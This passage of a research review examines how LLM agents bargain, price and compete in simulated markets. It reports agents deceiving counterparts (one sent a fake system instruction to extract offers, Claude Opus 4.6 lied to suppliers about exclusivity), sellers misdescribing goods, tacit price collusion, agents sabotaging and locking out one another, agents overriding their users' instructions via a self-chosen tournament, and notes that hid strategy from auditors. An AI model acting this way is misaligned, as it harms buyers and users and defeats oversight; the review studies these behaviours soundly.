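In the same experiment, buyers using a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 than buyers using DeepSeek-R1 did. Sellers using a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) looked for a similar gap in a market for real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, which posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

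Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The employees later exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the median price was only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Employees also completed about two more deals when they had Opus.

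The employees hardly seemed to notice. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The sample is too small to rule out that some people noticed a difference, but it was not obvious to most of them.

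Anthropic used two of its own models. Liang and Xu also found that the stronger of two OpenAI models got the larger share, whether it was buying or selling. Qwen3-Max's poor results as a seller show that this pattern does not hold across models from different companies.

### Warm and tough styles

Some of Anthropic's employees told their agents to bargain hard. This had no significant effect on whether an item sold, and buyers who did so paid no less. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set themselves.

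Style mattered more in a competition where people wrote the agents' full instructions. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, collected prompts from 278 people in over 40 countries and ran 180,098 negotiations. The agents bargained over a rental contract, a job offer, and the price of a table or chair. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

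Warm agents reached more deals than cold agents and earned more overall, although they earned fewer points per deal. Dominant agents got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal. A hypothetical example shows how a softer style can earn more overall. An agent that closes 80% of its negotiations and gets 45% of the surplus each time earns 36% of the total on average, while one that closes 60% and gets 55% earns 33%.

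MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was prompted to use ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible, and it did well at both reaching deals and getting good terms. Warmth and hard bargaining can therefore work together. However, people wrote their own prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may also have written better instructions in other respects.

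The competition also shows that failure to agree can be a problem for language models. The overall winner had one of the highest deal rates, at 81% of its negotiations, whereas nearly all of Liang and Xu's agents agreed. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side will keep negotiating anyway.

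A refusal also does less harm when an agent can make another proposal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models with 216 people and with purpose-built statistical agents in games with several players. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, even though others often rejected them. The language models proposed more cautious trades and earned about as much as people did.

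### The first offer wins

An opening price can influence the final price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $445 on average for a camera when the seller opened at $550, and $432 when the seller opened at $520. It paid $423 when it named the first price itself.

In markets with many sellers, a buyer's agent can also accept the first offer it receives. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that met every requirement at the lowest price, and the businesses' agents replied with proposals. Across the models tested, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never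 chose the third.

This rewards businesses for replying quickly. A business that expects to reply first has little reason to offer a low price, and one that expects to reply third gains little by cutting its price. If the same happened in real markets, sellers would spend money on faster replies instead of better products, and prices could stay high without any collusion.

How much customers lose is less certain. In a related test of whether agents favoured businesses at the top of a list, the businesses were identical, and if their proposals were identical too, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. A separate experiment does suggest a loss. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable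 businesses and then accepted an early, poor proposal.

### Bargaining with the same partner again

Almost all of this evidence comes from one-off bargains. Liang and Xu's agents negotiated a single contract, and Zhu and colleagues' agents negotiated a single sale. Vaccaro and colleagues note that they studied only single encounters, and the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* did not learn from past dealings. But companies such as Walmart already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, and they usually need to deal with those suppliers again. The agents that made price truces in Vending-Bench Arena did deal with each other repeatedly, but as competing sellers rather than as buyer and seller.

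The difference may matter most for deception. One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list their offers from opening to final, falsely promising that the answers "will not be visible to me". It then used the answers to push for better terms. Its counterparts' ratings of the experience were among the lowest 4% in the competition, but the agent never had to persuade them to deal with it again.

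Agents in Vending-Bench can return to the same suppliers all year. To get lower prices, Claude Opus 4.6 told suppliers that it bought only from them, although it was also ordering from others. Measuring how much money the lie saved would take a second run with the same orders and no lie.

A supplier that discovers such a lie can charge more later. Suppose the lie saves $10 on one order but adds $2 to the price of every order after that. With a discount factor *δ* between orders, the added cost in today's money is 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds $10 when *δ* is above 0.83. A company that orders every week has a discount factor well above that, so the lie would save money overall only if the supplier was unlikely to find out.

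## Do rival agents escalate in ways other than price?

Lying to a supplier gains money without changing any price. Sellers can also gain at the expense of customers and rivals by making worse goods, making false claims or obstructing a rival. These moves can be harder to detect than a price cut. Rivals see a new price at once and can match it in the next round, but they may not notice cheaper materials for months. In Keppo and colleagues' model, price cuts are harder to deter when rivals often fail to notice them, and the same applies to hidden cuts in quality. Sometimes quality is the only thing sellers can still change, because a platform sets the price, a cartel has fixed it or it is already close to cost.

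Suppose ten sellers each make one unit a round. A good unit costs $4 to make and is worth $12 to a buyer, while a poor one costs $2 and is worth $4. Buyers can't tell the units apart but know the average quality, and they pay what an average unit is worth. If all ten units are good, the price is $12 and each seller earns $8. A seller that switches to poor units saves $2 and lowers the price by $0.80, so it gains $1.20, and the other nine lose $0.80 each. Every seller gains by switching, whatever the others do. Once all ten have switched, the price is $4 and each earns $2.

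This is a race to the bottom in which every step is a best reply. Other escalations begin when an agent mistakes a rival's action for an attack. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agent would still gain from its step if it knew what its rivals were doing and why.

### Poor goods sold as good ones

The costs and values in this example come from *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which simulated an online marketplace. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The platform fixed the price at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. Each seller had $18 a round for production and chose both the true and the advertised quality. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying.

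An honest high-quality sale earned the seller $4 and left the buyer $4 better off. Selling a poor unit as a good one earned the seller $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. In a first experiment, where ratings were the only check on sellers, they misdescribed 26% of the units they listed.

A second experiment compared ratings alone with ratings plus deposits. A seller could deposit $8 to back a claim of high quality, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, lying earns the seller 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the $4 earned by being honest when *p* is above one quarter. The table gives per-run averages over five runs.

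| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Honest high-quality units | 216 | 365 |
| Honest low-quality units | 95 | 83 |
| Low quality sold as high | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With ratings alone, buyers lost $183 on the 46 misdescribed units. If those units had been as advertised, buyers would have gained $183 instead. Buyers did $709 better with deposits, but fewer false claims explain only $127 of that. Most of the difference came from the additional high-quality goods. Sellers spent 92% of their production budgets when deposits were available, compared with less than two thirds with ratings alone.

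The reported profits match what sellers would have earned if none had lost a deposit, so the 14 remaining false units must have carried no deposit or gone unchallenged. Deposits seem to have worked by changing what sellers chose to make, since sellers rarely or never lost them.

Ratings had little effect because buyers bought every unit on offer, whatever the seller's record. Lei and colleagues prove that under these conditions each seller earns most by lying in every round, and that no seller's choice affects another's profit. The sellers therefore lied because it was profitable, not because they were competing with each other. GPT-4o lied much less than it would have if it had only maximised profit. Its prompt may have made good ratings seem more valuable than they were, since it warned that buyers had limited budgets and that goods might go unsold.

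The researchers also interviewed the sellers during the simulation. Every seller chose to sell low quality when asked to imagine that the current round was the last. In 63% of interviews, sellers said they would discard a damaged identity and start again. These answers are weak evidence of intentions, because each question offered only two options and the one about identity told sellers they had already committed fraud. However, the sellers' own reasoning also suggests such intentions. With ratings alone, it turned more towards deception in rounds 8 to 10, when a bad rating had little time left to do harm.

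In another test, Lei and colleagues posted a notice that competitors had cut prices by 18% to 25%. Even with deposits available, false sales averaged 8.0 a run, compared with none after a notice about higher platform fees and 1.0 after one about debts. They suggest that deposits protect buyers less when margins shrink, but prices on the platform, and therefore margins, had not changed. The sellers were responding only to the notice. The number of false sales also varied so much between the five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

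### Training on whatever wins

A seller's agent may also learn to mislead customers without deciding to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated audience. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same real product, and 20 simulated customers picked the one they preferred. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the winning pitch and the reasoning behind it. The second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. The other tasks were writing campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles.

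The researchers then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
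| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

(The flags are for misrepresented products in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.)

The best-known figures from this paper are in its abstract, where two of the three comparisons pair results from different methods or models. The abstract sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from the simpler method and the second from text feedback. With the simpler method, deceptive pitches rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of the total. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement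 with 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method. The "sales" and "votes" are preferences in head-to-head comparisons, so a 6.3% increase means winning 56.3% of them.

False claims can explain little of the success in sales. Training added them to about 0.3% of Llama's pitches, so even if each one turned a loss into a win, they would explain only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point rise in its win rate. On social media, they could explain up to 3.1 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain. Some of the false claims were small, such as describing a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Llama's posts won more attention while containing less disinformation, so success doesn't require deception. But the rate of flagged content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour that El and Zou measured, although they had told the models to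 stay truthful.

People also preferred the pitches from Llama's trained version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This test measured appeal, not whether people believed the false claims.

The experiment covers only the first steps of a possible race. A seller that trains its model gains customers from a rival that doesn't. If the rival then trains its own model the same way, neither has an advantage, and buyers get more false claims from both. Switching to training with text feedback can then give one side a new advantage. On social media, Qwen trained this way won 53.6% of comparisons with the version trained by the simpler method, and its disinformation rate was 4.8% rather than 4.0%. For Llama in the sales task, the same step gained only half a point. These steps are best replies, but each seller is responding to what the audience likes and may never intend to mislead anyone.

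### A flooded queue and a joint defection

Anthropic's August 2026 post about its pricing game also describes agents competing for a shared resource. Several agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

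If a system accepts jobs in proportion to requests, each agent can gain by sending more of them. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second. An agent that sends 30 a second instead raises its share of accepted jobs from 10% to 77%. When all ten do the same, each is back at 10%, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. The bidding game of Yao and colleagues used a similar rule, but agents had to pay their bids, which kept the bids down. If requests are free, no such limit exists. The flood therefore probably grew because each agent's best response to the others was to send more requests, though Anthropic does not explain how its system chose which jobs to accept.

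Anthropic puts more weight on the agents' similarity, which it uses to explain both their collusion on prices and a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they all defected at once. But defecting is the best reply in any single round, so different agents would have faced the same temptation. Similarity could even have encouraged cooperation, because an agent that expected its copies to choose as it did would only have had to compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, and they all do better if they cooperate. Anthropic gives neither the payoffs nor the number of rounds, so the agents may have defected near a known last round, as theory predicts.

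### Withholding help for no gain

Agents sometimes obstruct others even when they gain nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information. Each task required four pieces, and an agent could ask others for the ones it lacked. Answering did not affect the sender's earnings. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue.

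Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked and always answered. The smaller o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. o3 could do the tasks, since it reached 95% when software answered every request automatically. It reached only 15% when software sent the requests and o3 had to answer them. A small bonus for each truthful answer helped models that had this problem.

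Yadav and colleagues conclude that several models actively withheld information. The evidence is less clear for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs. When software made the requests instead, o3-mini completed only 17% of the possible tasks, far fewer than when it made them itself. The software asked every holder for every missing piece of information, and the number of requests may have overwhelmed the agents. Either way, withholding was not a best reply, and no rival had done anything that the agents could have misread.

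### Three agents with incompatible orders

In Anthropic's most hostile experiment, the agents had conflicting orders and also misread the situation. Each of three copies of the same Claude model was ordered to rewrite the same program, on a shared machine, in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each group had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 groups for each model.

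All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They grew more aggressive, shutting down one another's programs, locking one another out of the machine and disguising their own code. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if an agent won by locking the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. A truce required all three agents to agree on how to end the conflict. One reader's summary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, ranks Sonnet 5 second for truces on Anthropic's chart.

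| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after a lockout that the agents reversed |
| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly within two hours, often with a lockout before any agreement |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly within two hours, with truces in some runs |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |

The 98% figure is based on how the runs ended, so it includes some that one agent had already won by force. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also turn to force more quickly.

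In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They then left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. Anthropic suspects that the two oldest models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. Telling some agents about the others' orders from the start would show how much of the sabotage depended on agents misreading each other, but Anthropic didn't test this.

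The agents would have been in conflict even with better information, because only one version could replace the original program. An agent that cared only about its own order could still gain by locking the others out. The misreading helps explain why the agents treated one another as enemies, and their incompatible orders gave them a reason to continue. To stop, an agent had to care about something besides its order, such as the harm to others or what its user would want.

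*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the results can't show how often such fights happen in practice, because the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents full control of the machine. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson expects that much smaller mistakes in agents' instructions could cause conflict if the agents are trained to pursue their goals more aggressively. Mythos 5's truces suggest that newer models won't necessarily be worse in this respect, but its agents did not always leave the decision to a person.

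In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared how well the program performed in each language. The agent assigned to Rust proposed "an objective, verifiable criterion" after concluding that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing a measure that suited it. The other two agents conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. If only one version could run, at least two users would be disappointed however the choice was made. But when agents asked a person to decide, the users could still choose which version to keep or make separate copies, while in the tournament runs the agents made that choice for them.

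## What stops a spiral, and does the same remedy invite collusion?

Truces ended many of the fights between Anthropic's agents, but sellers who agree to a truce in a price war have formed a cartel. A remedy for a price war keeps prices up, and may push them well above the competitive level. A remedy for collusion can instead push prices too low for sellers to earn a normal profit.

### Stopping the losses

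A price floor at cost stops a seller from following its rivals into a loss on every sale. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested such a floor with language model agents. Five firms sold the same good to about 30 customers a day for a simulated year. Each unit cost a firm $1. Each firm started with $500 and paid $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5% of its cash. A firm that ran out of cash left the market for good. Each customer compared one, three or five randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest.

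When customers compared three firms and no firm had a price floor, 13 of 15 Gemini 3 Flash firms and 10 of 15 GPT-5.4 firms went bankrupt over three runs. Prices in these markets ended at about three and a half times cost because the survivors had little competition left. No Claude Sonnet 4.6 firm went bankrupt under the same conditions.

The researchers then told some firms never to sell below cost, including overheads, and not to follow competitors' price cuts. These firms were also told to buy only the stock they expected to sell, and they reviewed their own best past days, so the trial tested more than a price floor. In runs where all five Gemini firms had these instructions, one of 15 firms went bankrupt. In runs where only three of the five had them, more than 80% of firms still failed, whether they used Gemini or GPT-5.4.

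A price floor protects a seller's margin, but the seller can still lose customers to firms that undercut it. If two of the five firms undercut the rest, a customer who compares three firms has a 90% chance of seeing at least one of those two. The three firms with a floor then share about three customers a day, too few to cover their overheads at any price below $3. Under the market's formula, a firm that sells nothing runs out of money in 51 days, even though it never sells at a loss.

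When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five had the instructions. Few failed when each customer saw only one firm, but a price cut wins no customers there, so firms had little reason to start a price war.

In the stable markets, prices ranged from 1.45 to 2.69 times unit cost. Five firms with equal sales would break even at about $1.33 before tax, so some of these prices left a comfortable profit. Karten and colleagues give no competitive benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether the instructions restored competitive prices or raised prices above that level.

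A price floor at cost would not stop every price war either. Four sellers in the logit market who charge 1.14 earn less than half the competitive profit but still cover their unit cost of 1. A floor at the competitive price of 1.33 would stop that war, but whoever sets it has to know how buyers respond to prices, and a floor set too high would keep prices above the competitive level, as a cartel does.

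A cap on bids or total spending limits losses in the dollar auction, where one more small raise always looks cheaper than losing the money already bid. A bidder that decides beforehand to spend at most a dollar cannot lose more than that. None of the auction experiments described earlier compared agents with and without such a cap.

A cap that applies to everyone and is below the item's value also reduces competition. If neither bidder in Fish and colleagues' auction could bid more than 0.8*v*, where *v* is the item's value, both would bid 0.8*v*. Each would win half the time and earn 0.10*v* a round on average, close to the 0.115*v* that GPT-4 agents earned when their prompt favoured low bids.

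A limit on how often prices change slows a spiral and gives people more time to notice it, but doesn't change its direction. The two Amazon booksellers' spiral took 51 daily exchanges, and at one exchange a week it would have taken almost a year. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) notes that fast repricing can shorten price wars, so a limit might make them last longer.

Slower repricing should also weaken collusion, because a seller that cuts its price keeps the extra customers for longer before its rivals respond. This effect hardly matters at practical repricing speeds. Four sellers in the logit market can sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor is above 0.56. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the discount factor falls that low only if each price lasts almost 12 years.

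A limit that applies only to some sellers may even raise prices. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) cites work by Brown and MacKay in which differences in repricing frequency led to collusive outcomes. A slow seller can raise its price knowing that a faster rival will follow it part of the way up.

None of the experiments with language model sellers tested a limit on price changes. The closest test is a variant by Bichler and colleagues in which agents made a new decision only every 50 rounds. Prices stayed high when those agents could read the raw history.

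Prompting an agent to consider a longer horizon gives it a reason not to cut its price first, since it has to weigh one round's gain against later losses. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two GPT-5-mini agents fought a price war when told to care only about the current round, but charged more than the monopoly price when told to be patient. With the study's main model, prices rose with the discount factor stated in the prompt. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, warnings about price wars also raised GPT-4's prices.

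A person can break a loop that none of the programs in it would stop. A seller could have its agent pause and ask a manager whenever its price falls below cost or moves by more than a set amount. None of the pricing experiments tested this. The outcome would depend heavily on the trigger. Managers tend to notice losses but not unusually high profits, and one who steps in only when the firm is losing money will end price wars but not collusion.

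### Two firms that share out two products

Research on remedies for collusion builds on an experiment in which firms divided up products instead of fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had LLM agents run two firms and decide each round how much of two products to make. If the firms made *Q* units of a product in total, its price was 100 − *Q*/2. One firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The agents saw the recent history and kept notes, but they could not send messages and did not know that the game would end after 50 rounds.

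The table applies these formulas to three possible outcomes.

| Each firm's output (cheaper product / other) | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 / 26.7 (one-round equilibrium) | 63.33 | 1,444 | 1,344 |
| 60 / 0 (divided, monopoly output) | 70.00 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 80 / 5 (nearly divided, high output) | 57.50 | 1,438 | 1,806 |

In a GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, each firm became the only maker of the product it could make more cheaply, and buyers' surplus fell to 73% of the equilibrium level. Neither firm returned to the product it had given up, although with output at the monopoly level, making 20 units of it would have gained the firm 200 in the first round. The researchers infer that the agents expected retaliation, but they did not test this by forcing a firm to return and observing its rival's response.

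Buyers do not always lose when firms divide a market. Many of the six models in the later version of the experiment divided it, but only a few limited output enough to harm buyers. In the original runs, which used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, firms often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. By the formulas, those quantities leave buyers a third better off than in equilibrium, and the firms earn slightly less.

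### A written ban and a system of fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used this market to compare three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored the market and penalised firms. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against itself and the other two, with 15 runs per pairing in each condition.

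The monitor is ordinary software that applies fixed thresholds to public results. It flags firms that change output in the same direction at the same time, firms whose outputs stay almost equal, a product dominated by one firm, and a firm that concentrates on one product. A first violation brings a warning. Further violations bring fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and persistent violators can be suspended from the market for several rounds. A firm that improves for two rounds gets a credit that lowers a later fine by one step. Each round, the firms' prompts include their current status and how to recover. The system never changes a firm's output directly.

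A fine deters collusion if the amount a firm expects to pay exceeds what it gains by colluding. In the table above, dividing the market at monopoly output earns each firm an extra 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which is enough to deter collusion if the fine is imposed in at least 57% of rounds. A fine of the whole profit is enough if it is imposed in 20% of rounds.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring with fines |
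|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average level of collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. GPT-5 Mini paired with itself had a higher average level with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Monitoring lowered the level in all six pairings, but the threat of penalties seldom stopped firms from breaking the rules. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

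The results may overstate the benefit to buyers, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion by concentration and specialisation, two of the things the monitor punished. A firm can improve both scores by making more of its costlier product, whatever happens to prices. Firms that make 80 units of one product and 5 of the other would count as severely collusive, even though buyers would be better off than in equilibrium. Sellers' profits fell by 16% with monitoring, but some of that drop came from fines, and the main results do not include buyers' surplus.

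### Damages, vetoes and an extra seller

Garra tested remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the two-seller logit market and judged them by their effect on prices. One was a prompt warning that the market was being monitored. Another was a third seller that chose a random price around 1.47 each round.

The remaining remedy charged sellers damages. Each seller built up a record *X* of how far it had priced above the competitive level, and a program reduced its profit according to

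$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,t} = \pi_{i,t} - \phi_t X_{i,t}$$

where *φ* is a probability of detection that rises with the average price. The agents saw the reduced profit but not the rule. The design follows a model by Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine leaves a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. With a fixed fine, sellers that collude at all pay the same for a small overcharge as for a large one.

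The table shows average prices over seven runs for each prompt, with the price index in brackets.

| Remedy | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (0.57) | 1.40 (−0.17) |
| Warning | 1.58 (0.24) | 1.45 (−0.04) |
| Damages | 1.51 (0.08) | 1.43 (−0.09) |
| Random third seller | 1.33 (−0.37) | 1.29 (−0.57) |

Damages brought the high prices close to the competitive level but not below it. The penalty shrinks with the overcharge, so it stops pushing prices down once they are competitive. Under the profit prompt, damages cost sellers about 5% of their profit near the end of the runs, and the agents' plans showed no clear sign that the agents had noticed a regulator.

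Prices had no such stopping point with the random third seller. Its presence lowers the competitive price for the two agents to 1.38, but they charged even less. If the third seller charges 1.47, the agents earn about 9% less under the profit prompt, and 17% less under the undercutting prompt, than they would by charging 1.38. The third seller did not deliberately undercut anyone, so the agents were driving prices down themselves.

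Written rules have affected models very differently. The ban in *Institutional AI* changed little, but Garra's warning removed more than half of the overcharge under the profit prompt. A similar instruction started a price war among Keppo and colleagues' patient GPT-5-mini agents.

The effect of stronger oversight also depends on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez ran a two-seller market in which an overseer could log an agent's decision, ask for one revision or veto the price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level. The revision request pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below that level, while GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it in all three conditions.

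The agents' notes suggest they understood the overseer's price cap differently. DeepSeek treated it as a target to exceed, while GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a hard limit and priced just below it. Claude described the lower price as its own discovery about the market. A cap set above the competitive price could therefore help models like GPT-5.4 mini collude by giving them all the same number to aim for.

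Anto and Vazquez also checked whether an auditor could learn an agent's strategy from its private notes, its public justification or a disclosure form. The form was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable. The public justification sometimes left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, and sometimes the notes did not reveal the strategy either.

Pressure from a seller's own firm can cancel the effect of oversight. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, having an overseer lowered prices when sellers could exchange messages but made almost no difference once the CEO sent a message demanding healthy margins.

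### Ending collusion that has already formed

A regulator or platform may notice high prices only after they have lasted for some time. *Sticky Collusion* tests what ends collusion at that stage, but its agents approve each other's work rather than set prices.

Two agents each check a piece of computer code and then judge the other's check. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, which is far too long for the 200-character messages they can send. An agent that follows this rule must therefore always reject. Accepting usually earns more reward, however, because agents are rewarded for verdicts that match the true quality of the work. A round counts as collusive if both agents accept.

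For each of three models, the experiment saved the histories of 15 pairs at their second collusive round. It then restarted play from each history several times, with one change each time. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
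| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent ended joint acceptance only when the reward had also stopped. Even then, the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the replacement always rejected. When the reward continued, collusion formed again within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Two fresh agents colluded that quickly in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the replacement came from a different company.

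Deleting only the past messages, only the private reflections or only the reasons for verdicts usually did not stop collusion. It continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part, and stopped only when GPT-6-Luna's past messages were deleted.

Collusion stopped at once when the experiment removed its cause by letting agents send complete logs. The agents then accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces of work. Before that change, accepting a summary was arguably a reasonable response to a rule nobody could follow, so this collusion may have been easier to end than a deliberate cartel.

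Profit is the reward in a market, and it does not stop, so the rows where the reward continues are the closest to pricing. They suggest that if a platform wiped sellers' memories, the sellers would return to high prices, quickly or slowly depending on the model. The comparison is loose because fresh agents in the approval task start by obeying the rule, whereas fresh pricing agents often start with high prices. Those high starting prices are why the pricing pilots in *Sticky Collusion* gave no usable test.

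It is also unclear what removing the cause would mean in a market where sellers simply want profit. Two possible causes are the goal in the prompt and the form of the price history. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents charged less when they saw a summary instead of the raw history.

### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

A platform can also change what buyers see without changing the pricing agents. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies two ways to do this, the simpler of which is to show each buyer only the cheapest sellers. In theory, competing sellers then cut their prices to cost to be shown, and buyers gain as long as the platform hides no more than about 63% of sellers.

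A cartel can evade the simple rule by having every member charge the same price, so that the platform picks among them at random. Each member still gets its share of sales over time. Prices fall slightly, but buyers lose more from having fewer products to choose from than they gain from the lower prices.

The second rule also rewards a seller for past price cuts. The cheapest seller gets the display and keeps it in the next round, unless the seller raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This protects a seller that leaves the cartel, because its former partners have to cut their prices very deeply to take its customers back.

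In the two-seller logit market, this protection makes leaving the cartel profitable however patient the sellers are. Suppose the platform shows one seller at a time, a rival must undercut the displayed price by more than 0.30 to take the display, and no price can be below the unit cost of 1. If both sellers charge the cartel's best price of 1.80 and each appears half the time, each earns an average of 0.276 a round. A seller that drops to 1.30 earns 0.283 a round and keeps the display forever, because a rival would have to charge less than 1 to take it. In theory, competition for the display then brings the price down to cost.

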